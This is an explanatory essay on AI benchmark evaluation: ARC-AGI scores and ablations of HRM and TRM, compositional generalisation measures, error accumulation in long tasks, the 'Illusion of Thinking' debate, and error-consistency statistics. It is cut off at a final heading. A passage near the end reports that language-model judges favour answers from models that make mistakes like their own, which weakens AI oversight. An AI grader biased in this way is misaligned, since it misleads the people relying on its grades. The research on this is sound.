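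To test the architecture, ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without being tuned for the task. The hierarchical design is therefore unnecessary for most of the score. It may still help a little, but HRM also does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which could explain some of its lead. The 67-cent model by mvakde supports the same conclusion, since it reached 44% using a small transformer with a learned code for each puzzle.

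Allowing one refinement, which means two passes instead of one, raised HRM's score by 13 points. Eight passes doubled the single-pass score. ARC Prize then took a model trained with up to 16 passes and allowed it only one when answering. It still beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, so refinement mostly helps HRM learn during training, and revising the draft when answering adds much less.

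Sapient trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, 400 training tasks and 160 tasks from a related collection called ConceptARC. In the most revealing ablation, ARC Prize used only the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, and the score fell from 41% to 31%. HRM could therefore reach about three quarters of its original score by training only on demonstrations from the tasks it was tested on.

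The opposite experiment, training on only the other 560 tasks, isn't possible because HRM wouldn't have learned the evaluation tasks' identifiers. In the run that scored 31%, HRM trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together, so training on one could still improve its results on another. ARC Prize didn't have time to train HRM on each puzzle separately, but guessed that it would score close to the 21% of CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time. If so, about half of HRM's 41% comes from each puzzle's own demonstrations and about a quarter from the other evaluation tasks.

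ARC Prize describes this as "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks", but makes clear in the same analysis that it isn't leakage, because HRM never trains on the test pairs. The weights store a procedure for each puzzle, which HRM has to apply to a grid it hasn't seen.

### Votes and identifiers in a Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) reduces HRM's design to one network with 7 million parameters. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per task and won first prize for papers in 2025. That December, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the result. Their paper, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, counts only the model's top answer on each of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

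In the official procedure, TRM answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and the most common grid becomes its answer. This scored 40%, compared with 29.25% for a single pass on the original puzzle, so voting added 10.75 points, or 43 tasks. At about 32 milliseconds per pass, 1,000 passes take half a minute if run one after another, which is practical for such a tiny model but would not be for most large ones.

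TRM also trained on altered copies, so the 29.25% score still includes the effect of augmentation in training. The experiment isolates only the effect of using the copies in the vote. For HRM, ARC Prize found that the copies matter more in training than in voting, and that 300 per task do nearly as well as 1,000.

Roye-Azar and colleagues then replaced each puzzle identifier with a blank one or with another puzzle's identifier, leaving the grids and weights unchanged. The score fell to 0% both times, which shows that TRM needs the correct identifier to solve any puzzle. The result does not show more than this. TRM takes its inputs in the same way as HRM, so the identifier is its only link to the demonstrations, and a person who saw a test grid and no demonstrations would also score about zero.

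TRM's training data almost certainly included identifiers of evaluation puzzles. Otherwise the correct identifier would work no better than a random one, and the baseline would be close to 0% as well. Roye-Azar and colleagues say that the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with those in training, which makes sense if they mean only the 400 tasks of the official training set. More convincingly, they suggest that the identifier works as a key to a stored procedure for one puzzle, although they didn't look inside the network to confirm it.

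Recursion while answering raised the score only slightly, from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end. As with HRM, the repeated steps may matter in training, but the finished model behaves almost like a single-pass system. Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one copy of TRM, which they say uses four recursion cycles, while the strongest version uses six.

They also compared TRM with Llama 3 8B, a language model about a thousand times larger, which scored 2.15% after simple fine-tuning on the official training tasks. This supports their claim that TRM is efficient, but it is weak evidence about architecture because TRM, unlike Llama, had trained on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations.

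### From 24% to 91% in a year

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. Its three highest scores on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 all relied on adaptation:

| Team | Score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVARC | 24.03% | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training, combined with components based on TRM |
| The ARChitects | 16.53% | A model that fills in hidden cells and repeatedly revises its own grid |
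| MindsAI | 12.64% | Test-time training and ensembles of augmented copies |

NVIDIA, whose team built NVARC, attributes the win to synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The ARChitects started from a language model trained to replace masked text, and fine-tuned it to fill in a blank output grid. They then fed the model's guesses back into it so that it could improve them.

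A year later, the best score on the private tasks was 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, achieved it, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The results came out on 4 December. Tufa Labs finished second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not show how much each contributed. Others should be able to find out from the winners' code, which teams must publish to receive any prize, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page.

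Tufa Labs had also won an earlier round of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which ended in June. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winning system, The Duck, which runs an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model writes Python code to examine the game, takes an action, looks at the result and writes more code, while the harness keeps deleting the oldest messages so that play can continue. The model's weights never change, so the system adapts only through the code and the recent history. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry had a module for scoring alternative actions and a prompt for cautious moves, but its best run had both switched off.

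For the grid puzzles, Nguyen and Trinh compared methods on the competition's hardware. Their best version of NVARC, which trains on every test puzzle, averaged 33.06% on the semi-private tasks. A general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters went from 26.81% to 44.03%, with its weights fixed during the test. Most of that gain came from how they ran it. Every test input got one long attempt before any got a second, and the model followed each answer with a Python program that the system checked on the demonstrations. A larger reasoning model with a program-checking tool reached 56.67%. Test-time training is no longer essential for a good score under these limits. But NVARC's model has only 4 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that test-time training is the worse method.

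### Learning a task or engineering for a test

ARC Prize wrote in its review of the 2025 results that "adaptation is the core mode of intelligence," in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. On this view, a system that works out an unfamiliar rule from three examples during the test has done what the test requires, whether it stores the rule in weights, in Python or in English. Results from the first ARC competition, in 2020, give this view some support. No deep learning system scored above 1%, and the systems of that period didn't adapt to each puzzle.

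The Decoder is more critical, arguing that specialised models and techniques such as test-time training have turned a test of abstraction into an optimisation problem. A lot of evidence supports this. People chose the rotations and colour swaps because they knew ARC, and developers generated millions of puzzles to resemble it. ARC Prize itself says that the refinement harnesses it saw in 2025 were specific to their domain. It adds that models can now overfit even to hidden tasks if these are similar enough to public ones.

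The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the same systems. Working out a rule from new demonstrations is learning, whereas the knowledge that the rule will still hold after a quarter turn is engineered in beforehand. A headline score combines the two, but an evaluator could separate them with puzzles in the same format whose rules depend on a fixed direction or a particular colour, such as "red cells always move up". A system that owes its score to learning should cope with these puzzles after some extra practice, while one that depends on the altered copies should do much worse.

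Methods that adapt at test time differ in whether learning carries over between puzzles. The test-time training described above resets the weights after each puzzle, so what it learns from one doesn't help with the next, whereas people improve with practice. HRM trains on all its puzzles together and gains about 10 points from the 560 tasks outside the test, which is modest but real transfer. But HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on it. ARC Prize hypothesises that HRM's approach won't generalise, because the rule it learns remains implicit in the weights.

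### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test data, which is contamination, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests when training a model, before it is tested. They consider the second legitimate, but it distorts comparisons between models when some developers do more of it than others. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing scores.

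Suppose an old model scores 40% and a new one 55%. After identical fine-tuning, they score 60% and 61%. Nearly all of the 15-point lead then came from preparation that the old model had lacked. If they score 60% and 75% instead, the new model has some advantage that this preparation can't supply. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this method to a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. Newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, and the fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

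The adjusted score is more useful to researchers than to buyers, because someone who uses the new model without further training gets the 55% however the model achieved it. Adjusting scores is also difficult in practice, since outsiders can't freely fine-tune many commercial models and a single training recipe may suit one model better than another.

Small ARC models need little enough compute that researchers can run matched comparisons, as ARC Prize did in its transformer experiment. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) did the same for a new variant of TRM, using the original's data, splits and augmentations. The variant scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 5.4 points more than TRM's published result, and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, 0.5 points more. The rival model URM has reported scores of 53.8% and 16.0%, but it is a larger network and was trained for twice as many passes through the data, so its higher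 scores are weak evidence of which design is better.

Equal preparation can't settle every comparison between systems that adapt during the test. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that learns from the demonstrations in its input without updating its weights for each puzzle. The model solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, using less than a second of chip time per task. The public collections that the paper lists as training data don't include the evaluation set. HRM scored higher on the same tasks, at 41%, but it had trained on their demonstration pairs. A fair comparison would let both systems train on those pairs or neither, but HRM can't answer at all without that training.

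## Compositional generalisation

An evaluator can also ask whether a system can combine its rules in new ways, whether it learned them before the test or during it. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to handle new combinations of parts after meeting those parts only in other combinations. The paper quotes an example from the cognitive scientists Lake and Baroni, in which someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax".

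The earlier puzzle requires both making objects fall and recolouring the largest one. A system that has practised the two rules only separately generalises compositionally if it solves the puzzle by applying them together. If it has already seen that puzzle and its answer, it may only be recalling the answer. Transfer to a new subject area, as in the CORE-Bench test on new disciplines, differs from compositional generalisation because the parts themselves may be unfamiliar. Solving longer problems, such as a grid with 30 falling objects instead of three, needs no new combination of rules. Length and composition are easy to confuse because combining more parts usually makes a task longer.

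### Holding out combinations

The classic test keeps some combinations out of the training data. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, a model translates commands into sequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example in this style, training a model on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and then testing it on "jump twice and turn left". Training must include every word and every rule for joining words, but none of the combinations in the test. COGS, from 2020, also tests models on familiar words in new combinations.

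That leaves open how different the test combinations should be. Keysers and colleagues answered this with a formula, which they used to build CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many of them about films, that a model has to turn into database queries. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. If p is a compound's share of the training data and q is its share of the test data, then

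compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

where the sum runs over all compounds. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if training and test have no compound in common. Here is a simplified case with four compounds:

| Compound | Training share | Test share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Who directed ...?" | 45% | 5% |
| "Did ... produce ...?" | 45% | 5% |
| "Who produced ...?" | 5% | 45% |
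| "Did ... direct ...?" | 5% | 45% |

Each verb and each form of question makes up half of both sets, so the atoms match perfectly. The compound divergence is only 0.15, even though the common compounds in one set are rare in the other. It is this low because the small exponent on p makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. If the 5% shares fell to zero and the 45% shares rose to 50%, the divergence would be 1.

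The hardest CFQ splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7, while the atoms stay nearly the same between training and test. Training on short queries and testing on long ones gives only 0.18, although the test queries are about twice as long. Length and novelty of combination can therefore be separated, but not completely, because training queries in the hardest splits are still 16% to 27% shorter than test queries.

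The three neural network designs that Keysers and colleagues tested failed to generalise compositionally, and their accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up on larger training sets, notes that accuracy also fell with rising divergence for designs made specifically for such tests.

### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Evaluators can't hold combinations out of the training data of a finished commercial model, but they can test each part of a question and the whole question separately. Press and colleagues introduced this approach with OpenAI's GPT-3 models and called their measure the compositionality gap. Among the questions for which a model gets every part right, the gap is the share for which it gets the whole question wrong.

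*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses tasks such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet fail to give the birth year of the book's author.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered each part of 20 two-part questions but only 12 of the combined questions, a gap of 40%. With different wording, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. The small models in this test often stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

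Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap shrinks as models get larger, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but hardly shrinks among the largest models. Reasoning helped more. On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. A reasoning model can write down the author's name and then look up that person's birth year, so it answers two easy questions instead of one harder one.

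But a model that combines facts perfectly can also show a compositionality gap. If it recalls each fact on 90% of attempts, it may well answer both parts correctly when asked separately, then fail to recall one of the facts on the combined question. It would recall both on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of combined questions, so the evaluator would measure a gap of 19%.

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) try to remove this effect. They count a question only if the model recalls every fact consistently under several wordings and answers each part correctly. Without the consistency check, measured failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher. Their questions are about dates and the order of events, such as which of two inventions came first.

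Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had nearly equal factual stability, between 88% and 90%, but very different results on two-fact questions. Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed three of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed nine of 19. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to training after pretraining, in which Qwen3 learned from rewards for correct outcomes while DeepHermes imitated another model's written reasoning. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the samples are small and the models started from different base models. A controlled experiment on one base model supports the claim that training after pretraining matters. Training with rewards on four-fact questions cut failures on them by 45 to 62 points and barely changed factual stability. The improvement carried over only weakly to longer chains.

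Yu and colleagues also found that letting models reason in writing cut failures by a factor of three to five, which suggests that much of the gap comes from having to answer immediately. The number of facts in a question isn't a good guide to its difficulty. On questions with four facts, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of those about what came next and 92.9% of those about ranking events.

A model can fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. When Yu and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt, Qwen2.5 answered all the parts correctly in 36 of 165 cases. They report that it failed 88.9% of the combined questions in those cases, although the results for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures, or 78%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks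 when one of the second three was born. No model in the study reliably beat random guessing, including models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

These are small models, and the larger ones that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested date from 2025 or earlier. The results don't show how large the gap is for the leading systems of late 2026.

### Combined rules in grid puzzles

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 partly around failures of composition. Its 2025 launch announcement describes three kinds of task that were difficult for reasoning models. Some require applying several rules at once, or rules that affect each other. In others, how a rule applies depends on context, such as a feature of the object. In the third kind, shapes act as symbols, for instance by indicating how to colour other shapes. ARC Prize found that the same models could consistently discover and apply rules when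 a task had only one or very few.

Early scores fit that description. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort scored 35% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the system that won the 2024 competition fell from 53.5% to 3%. The average human tester scored about the same on both, 64% and 60%. But ARC Prize had also removed tasks that brute-force search could solve, so composition isn't the only difference between the versions. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test each rule separately, so a failure could mean either that the system missed a rule or that it knew all the rules and couldn't combine them.

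*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses small grid puzzles as a more direct test. In each puzzle, three features of an object determine what happens to it. For example, its shape might mean "rotate clockwise", its colour "move right", and a certain neighbour "grow to the left". The meanings change from puzzle to puzzle.

In the easier condition, a model sees three examples with all three changes together and applies the same combination to a new grid. In the harder one, it sees six examples with a single change and six with two, and has to work out what happens when all three apply:

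| Model | Sees the full combination | Has to combine the parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter ARC model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Same ARC model with test-time training | not tested | 78.2% |
| Small model trained to combine rules | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The ARC model, from the winning system of 2024, scored almost perfectly in one condition and near zero in the other. The low score rose to 78% when the model first trained on the puzzle's 12 examples, which never include the full combination. For this model, at least, the low score didn't reflect a fixed inability to combine rules.

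The small model has only 5.7 million parameters. Mondorf and colleagues trained it with a method that Lake and Baroni had used in 2023 to match human performance on made-up languages. The model is trained on tens of thousands of puzzles whose rules keep changing, so memorising what a colour means does not help. The test used combinations of changes that did not occur in its training. However, the small model had trained extensively on this puzzle format and the general models had not, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model is better at composition in general.

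The two conditions differ in more than composition, because a model that has to combine the parts also has to discover three separate meanings, each from a handful of examples. In over 30% of its failures, o3-mini applied one of the correct changes and left out the others, so it had apparently learned part of the rule in those cases. The small model also relied heavily on examples that combined two changes. Without them, its average accuracy over four versions of the test fell from 86.7% to 21.0%.

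### Small errors in long tasks

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time, because 0.95^10 is 0.599. At 20 steps its success rate is 36%, and at 100 steps it is 0.6%. The model can be good at combining steps and still score close to zero, because one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

An evaluator can compare the model's results with this calculation. If the model completes 60% of ten-step tasks, single-step errors account for all of its failures, but if it completes 20%, something else is also causing failures. The comparison assumes that errors are independent, that the model never corrects them and that its accuracy doesn't change during the task.

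Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task a model can complete with probability s, given step accuracy p:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising step accuracy to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, increases that length tenfold, to about 693 steps.

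They then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had become less accurate on individual turns and completed fewer than half its runs without error.

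To find out why, the team replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did on the 100th turn, as if it were continuing a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect. In a separate test of how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

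### The "Illusion of Thinking" exchange

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which makes the best-known claim that reasoning models break down as problems become more complex. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

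The models' accuracy on every puzzle fell to about zero beyond a certain puzzle size. They also began to write less reasoning near that size, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills.

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test's design caused the failures. The reply credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that the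 test had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

The River Crossing objection was correct, and a revised version of the Apple paper dropped the impossible cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse came much earlier. Models typically made their first mistake about 40 moves into the 255-move solution for eight disks, far below the token limit. On River Crossing they already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen calculates that models reach the token limit at 12 or 13 disks, and he concedes that most failed before nine. His remaining explanation is that they chose to stop early, which doesn't account for illegal moves near the beginning.

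*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing it did far better than the Apple results would suggest, solving puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so length was not what made that puzzle hard.

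Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time, but its accuracy was close to zero. A rising error rate, like the one Sinha and colleagues measured, could produce such a sudden drop. They regard the failures as mistakes in carrying out a plan, which would also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference.

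With enough error correction, even small errors stop mattering. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software asks for one move at a time and repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly is

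p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the system would have about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning were good enough. However, the software divided the task and carried the state from one step to the next, so the result is evidence about the whole system, not about what its model can combine on its own.

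The exchange provides less evidence about compositional generalisation than the word "complexity" suggests, because a larger Tower of Hanoi repeats the same few rules and the recursive method for solving it is widely known. The Apple tests mostly measured whether models could follow familiar rules for longer.

### Does the measure reveal how a score was reached?

In the best case, a composition test can distinguish two systems with identical accuracy. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models all 16 examples of a code that turns four letters into a grid of 16 cells, where each letter controls four cells, and asked them to write a program that reproduces the examples. A program that works out each letter's effect separately scores 100, while one that lists the 16 answers scores 0. Errors also lower the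 score.

o3-mini's programs averaged 0.27 errors per 16 examples and scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row. They averaged only 0.07 errors but scored 0.7 when each letter controlled four randomly placed cells. The programs were almost always right in both cases, but in the second they were essentially lists of answers. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. However, a list may have been the easiest correct program to write, so writing one doesn't prove that the model couldn't find the rule.

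A correct answer to a question that combines several facts is limited evidence of how the model reached it. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that one fact is often enough to answer a question that seems to need two. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of the intermediate step inside Llama 3 (3B). When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they could usually detect the English opposite first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they generally found no trace of the director, even if the answer was right. Their method may miss some intermediate steps, but the results suggest that a model can learn a direct link from film to year.

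The most serious objection is that outsiders don't know which combinations were in a commercial model's training data. Xu and colleagues call this combination leakage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate compound divergence for such a model, because the formula needs each compound's share of the training data. Evidence of exposure to ARC puzzles exists, though it is indirect. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helps but can't say by how much. The 91.25% that a competition entry reached on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026 therefore doesn't measure composition alone.

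Leakage affects high scores much more than low ones. Having seen a combination before should make it easier, so if a model answers questions about the parts correctly but still fails the combination, that is useful evidence whatever its training data contained. For high scores, the best remedy is to control what the model is trained on. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) did this with facts about 100,000 people, some of whom never appeared in training examples that combined facts. For those people, the baseline models answered 97% of the questions about single facts correctly but almost always failed questions that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Such experiments can establish that composition failed, but only for models that researchers train themselves.

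The other objection is that people also combine rules imperfectly. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that critics have long made this point against theories of the mind as a logical machine. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but the average tester solved only 60% of them. A nonzero compositionality gap is therefore not enough to conclude that a model lacks a human ability. To compare models with people, an evaluator would need to test people on the same parts and combinations, and decide whether they may use pencil and paper, since models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. However well people do, the measure still serves the narrower purpose of explaining a benchmark score. If a system solves 90% of puzzles with one rule and 10% of those that combine two of the same rules, its overall score depends heavily on how many of each the benchmark contains.

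## Patterns of error

Two systems that each fail 20 of 100 tasks may share all of those failures or none. An evaluator can learn more than the count by checking whether a system fails the same tasks as another system or as people do, and whether it fails them again on a second attempt.

### Error consistency

Two accurate systems will often agree by chance. If each solves 80% of tasks and their successes are unrelated, both will solve 64% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and both will fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will have the same result on 68%.

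Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, remove this chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, a formula that social scientists use to compare human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a task if both solve it or both fail it. For systems with accuracies p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Geirhos and colleagues call the result error consistency. For two systems that each solve 80 of 100 tasks, it works out as follows:

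| Failures in common | Tasks both solve | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning for two systems of equal accuracy. They treat κ as the share of tasks on which the second system copies the first one's result, if it otherwise succeeds or fails independently at its usual rate. Two systems with ten failures in common have a κ of 0.375, as if one had copied 37.5% of its results from the other.

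κ can't reach 1 if the two systems' accuracies differ. If one system solves 90% of tasks and another solves 60%, κ is only 0.29 even when the weaker one fails every task that the stronger one fails. A perfect system has a κ of 0 with any imperfect one, and for two perfect systems the formula divides zero by zero.

### One model in two harnesses

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 CORE-Bench tasks (82.1%) in each of two harnesses, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues don't report κ for this pair, but their counts are enough to calculate it. The observed agreement is 27/39, or 69.2%, and the expected agreement is 0.821² + 0.179², or 70.5%, which gives a κ of about −0.04.

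The same model's runs in the two harnesses had one failure in common, and chance alone would produce 1.3 on average. The failures therefore overlapped about as much as they would if the runs were unrelated. The negative sign of κ is not meaningful, because a second shared failure would have raised κ to 0.13.

Two systems can use the same strategy and still have a κ of zero if their errors are random. For example, a model that fails at random on a fifth of its attempts, whatever the task, would have a κ of about 0 with a second run of itself, though its method hadn't changed. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that a κ of zero implies two different strategies is therefore too strong for systems with random errors.

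A high κ is ambiguous too. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting methods that work differently but always produce the same list. They conclude that similar errors are necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also produce a positive κ, and may fully explain a modest one. Suppose two systems always solve the easy half of the tasks, and each has a 60% chance of solving each of the rest. Both score 80%. Even if their failures on the hard tasks are independent, κ will be 0.25, because neither system ever fails on the easy ones.

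κ is very imprecise on small benchmarks. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating κ on many random samples of the task results, drawn with repeats allowed. With 400 tasks, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 tasks and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 tasks, so κ could show little more than whether two systems fail on nearly the same puzzles.

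### Language models that make the same mistakes

κ ignores what the wrong answers were. Two systems that fail the same 20 tasks get a κ of 1 even if they give a different wrong answer every time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this with a measure for multiple-choice tests called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula as κ but counts agreement only when two models choose the same option. If the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of just the final choices.

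Two models that each score 80% on four-option questions and fail the same ones have a CAPA of 1 if they always choose the same wrong option and 0.42 if they never do. The agreement expected from independent models is 0.8 × 0.8 plus a third of 0.2 × 0.2, since each question has three wrong options.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain some of it, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

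*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other data. Some pairs of models had an obvious reason to make similar errors, such as two Llama models that shared an underlying language model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Question difficulty alone can't easily explain agreement this close. A shared origin or shared training data seems more likely, but the answers can't show which.

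Shared mistakes limit what a user gains by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models outvoting better ones could explain only part of the vote's low score, because 15 models that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would reach about 98% by majority vote.

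A language model that grades a benchmark can also distort the scores by favouring models that make mistakes similar to its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models with mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

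A single run per model can mislead because a language model's answers vary between runs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs every run of one model with every run of another. If each model answers a question five times, there are 25 pairs. If the first model gives the wrong answer B in three runs, the second gives B in two, and all other runs are right, then six pairs share a wrong answer and six have two right answers. The measure leaves out the pairs with two right answers, so the result is 6 of the remaining 19 pairs, or 32%.

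Correlated errors are harder to interpret when the tasks are forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Removing questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training made no real difference. But the human figures come from other studies, and unpredictable events can raise such correlations. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors.

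### Human errors and machine errors

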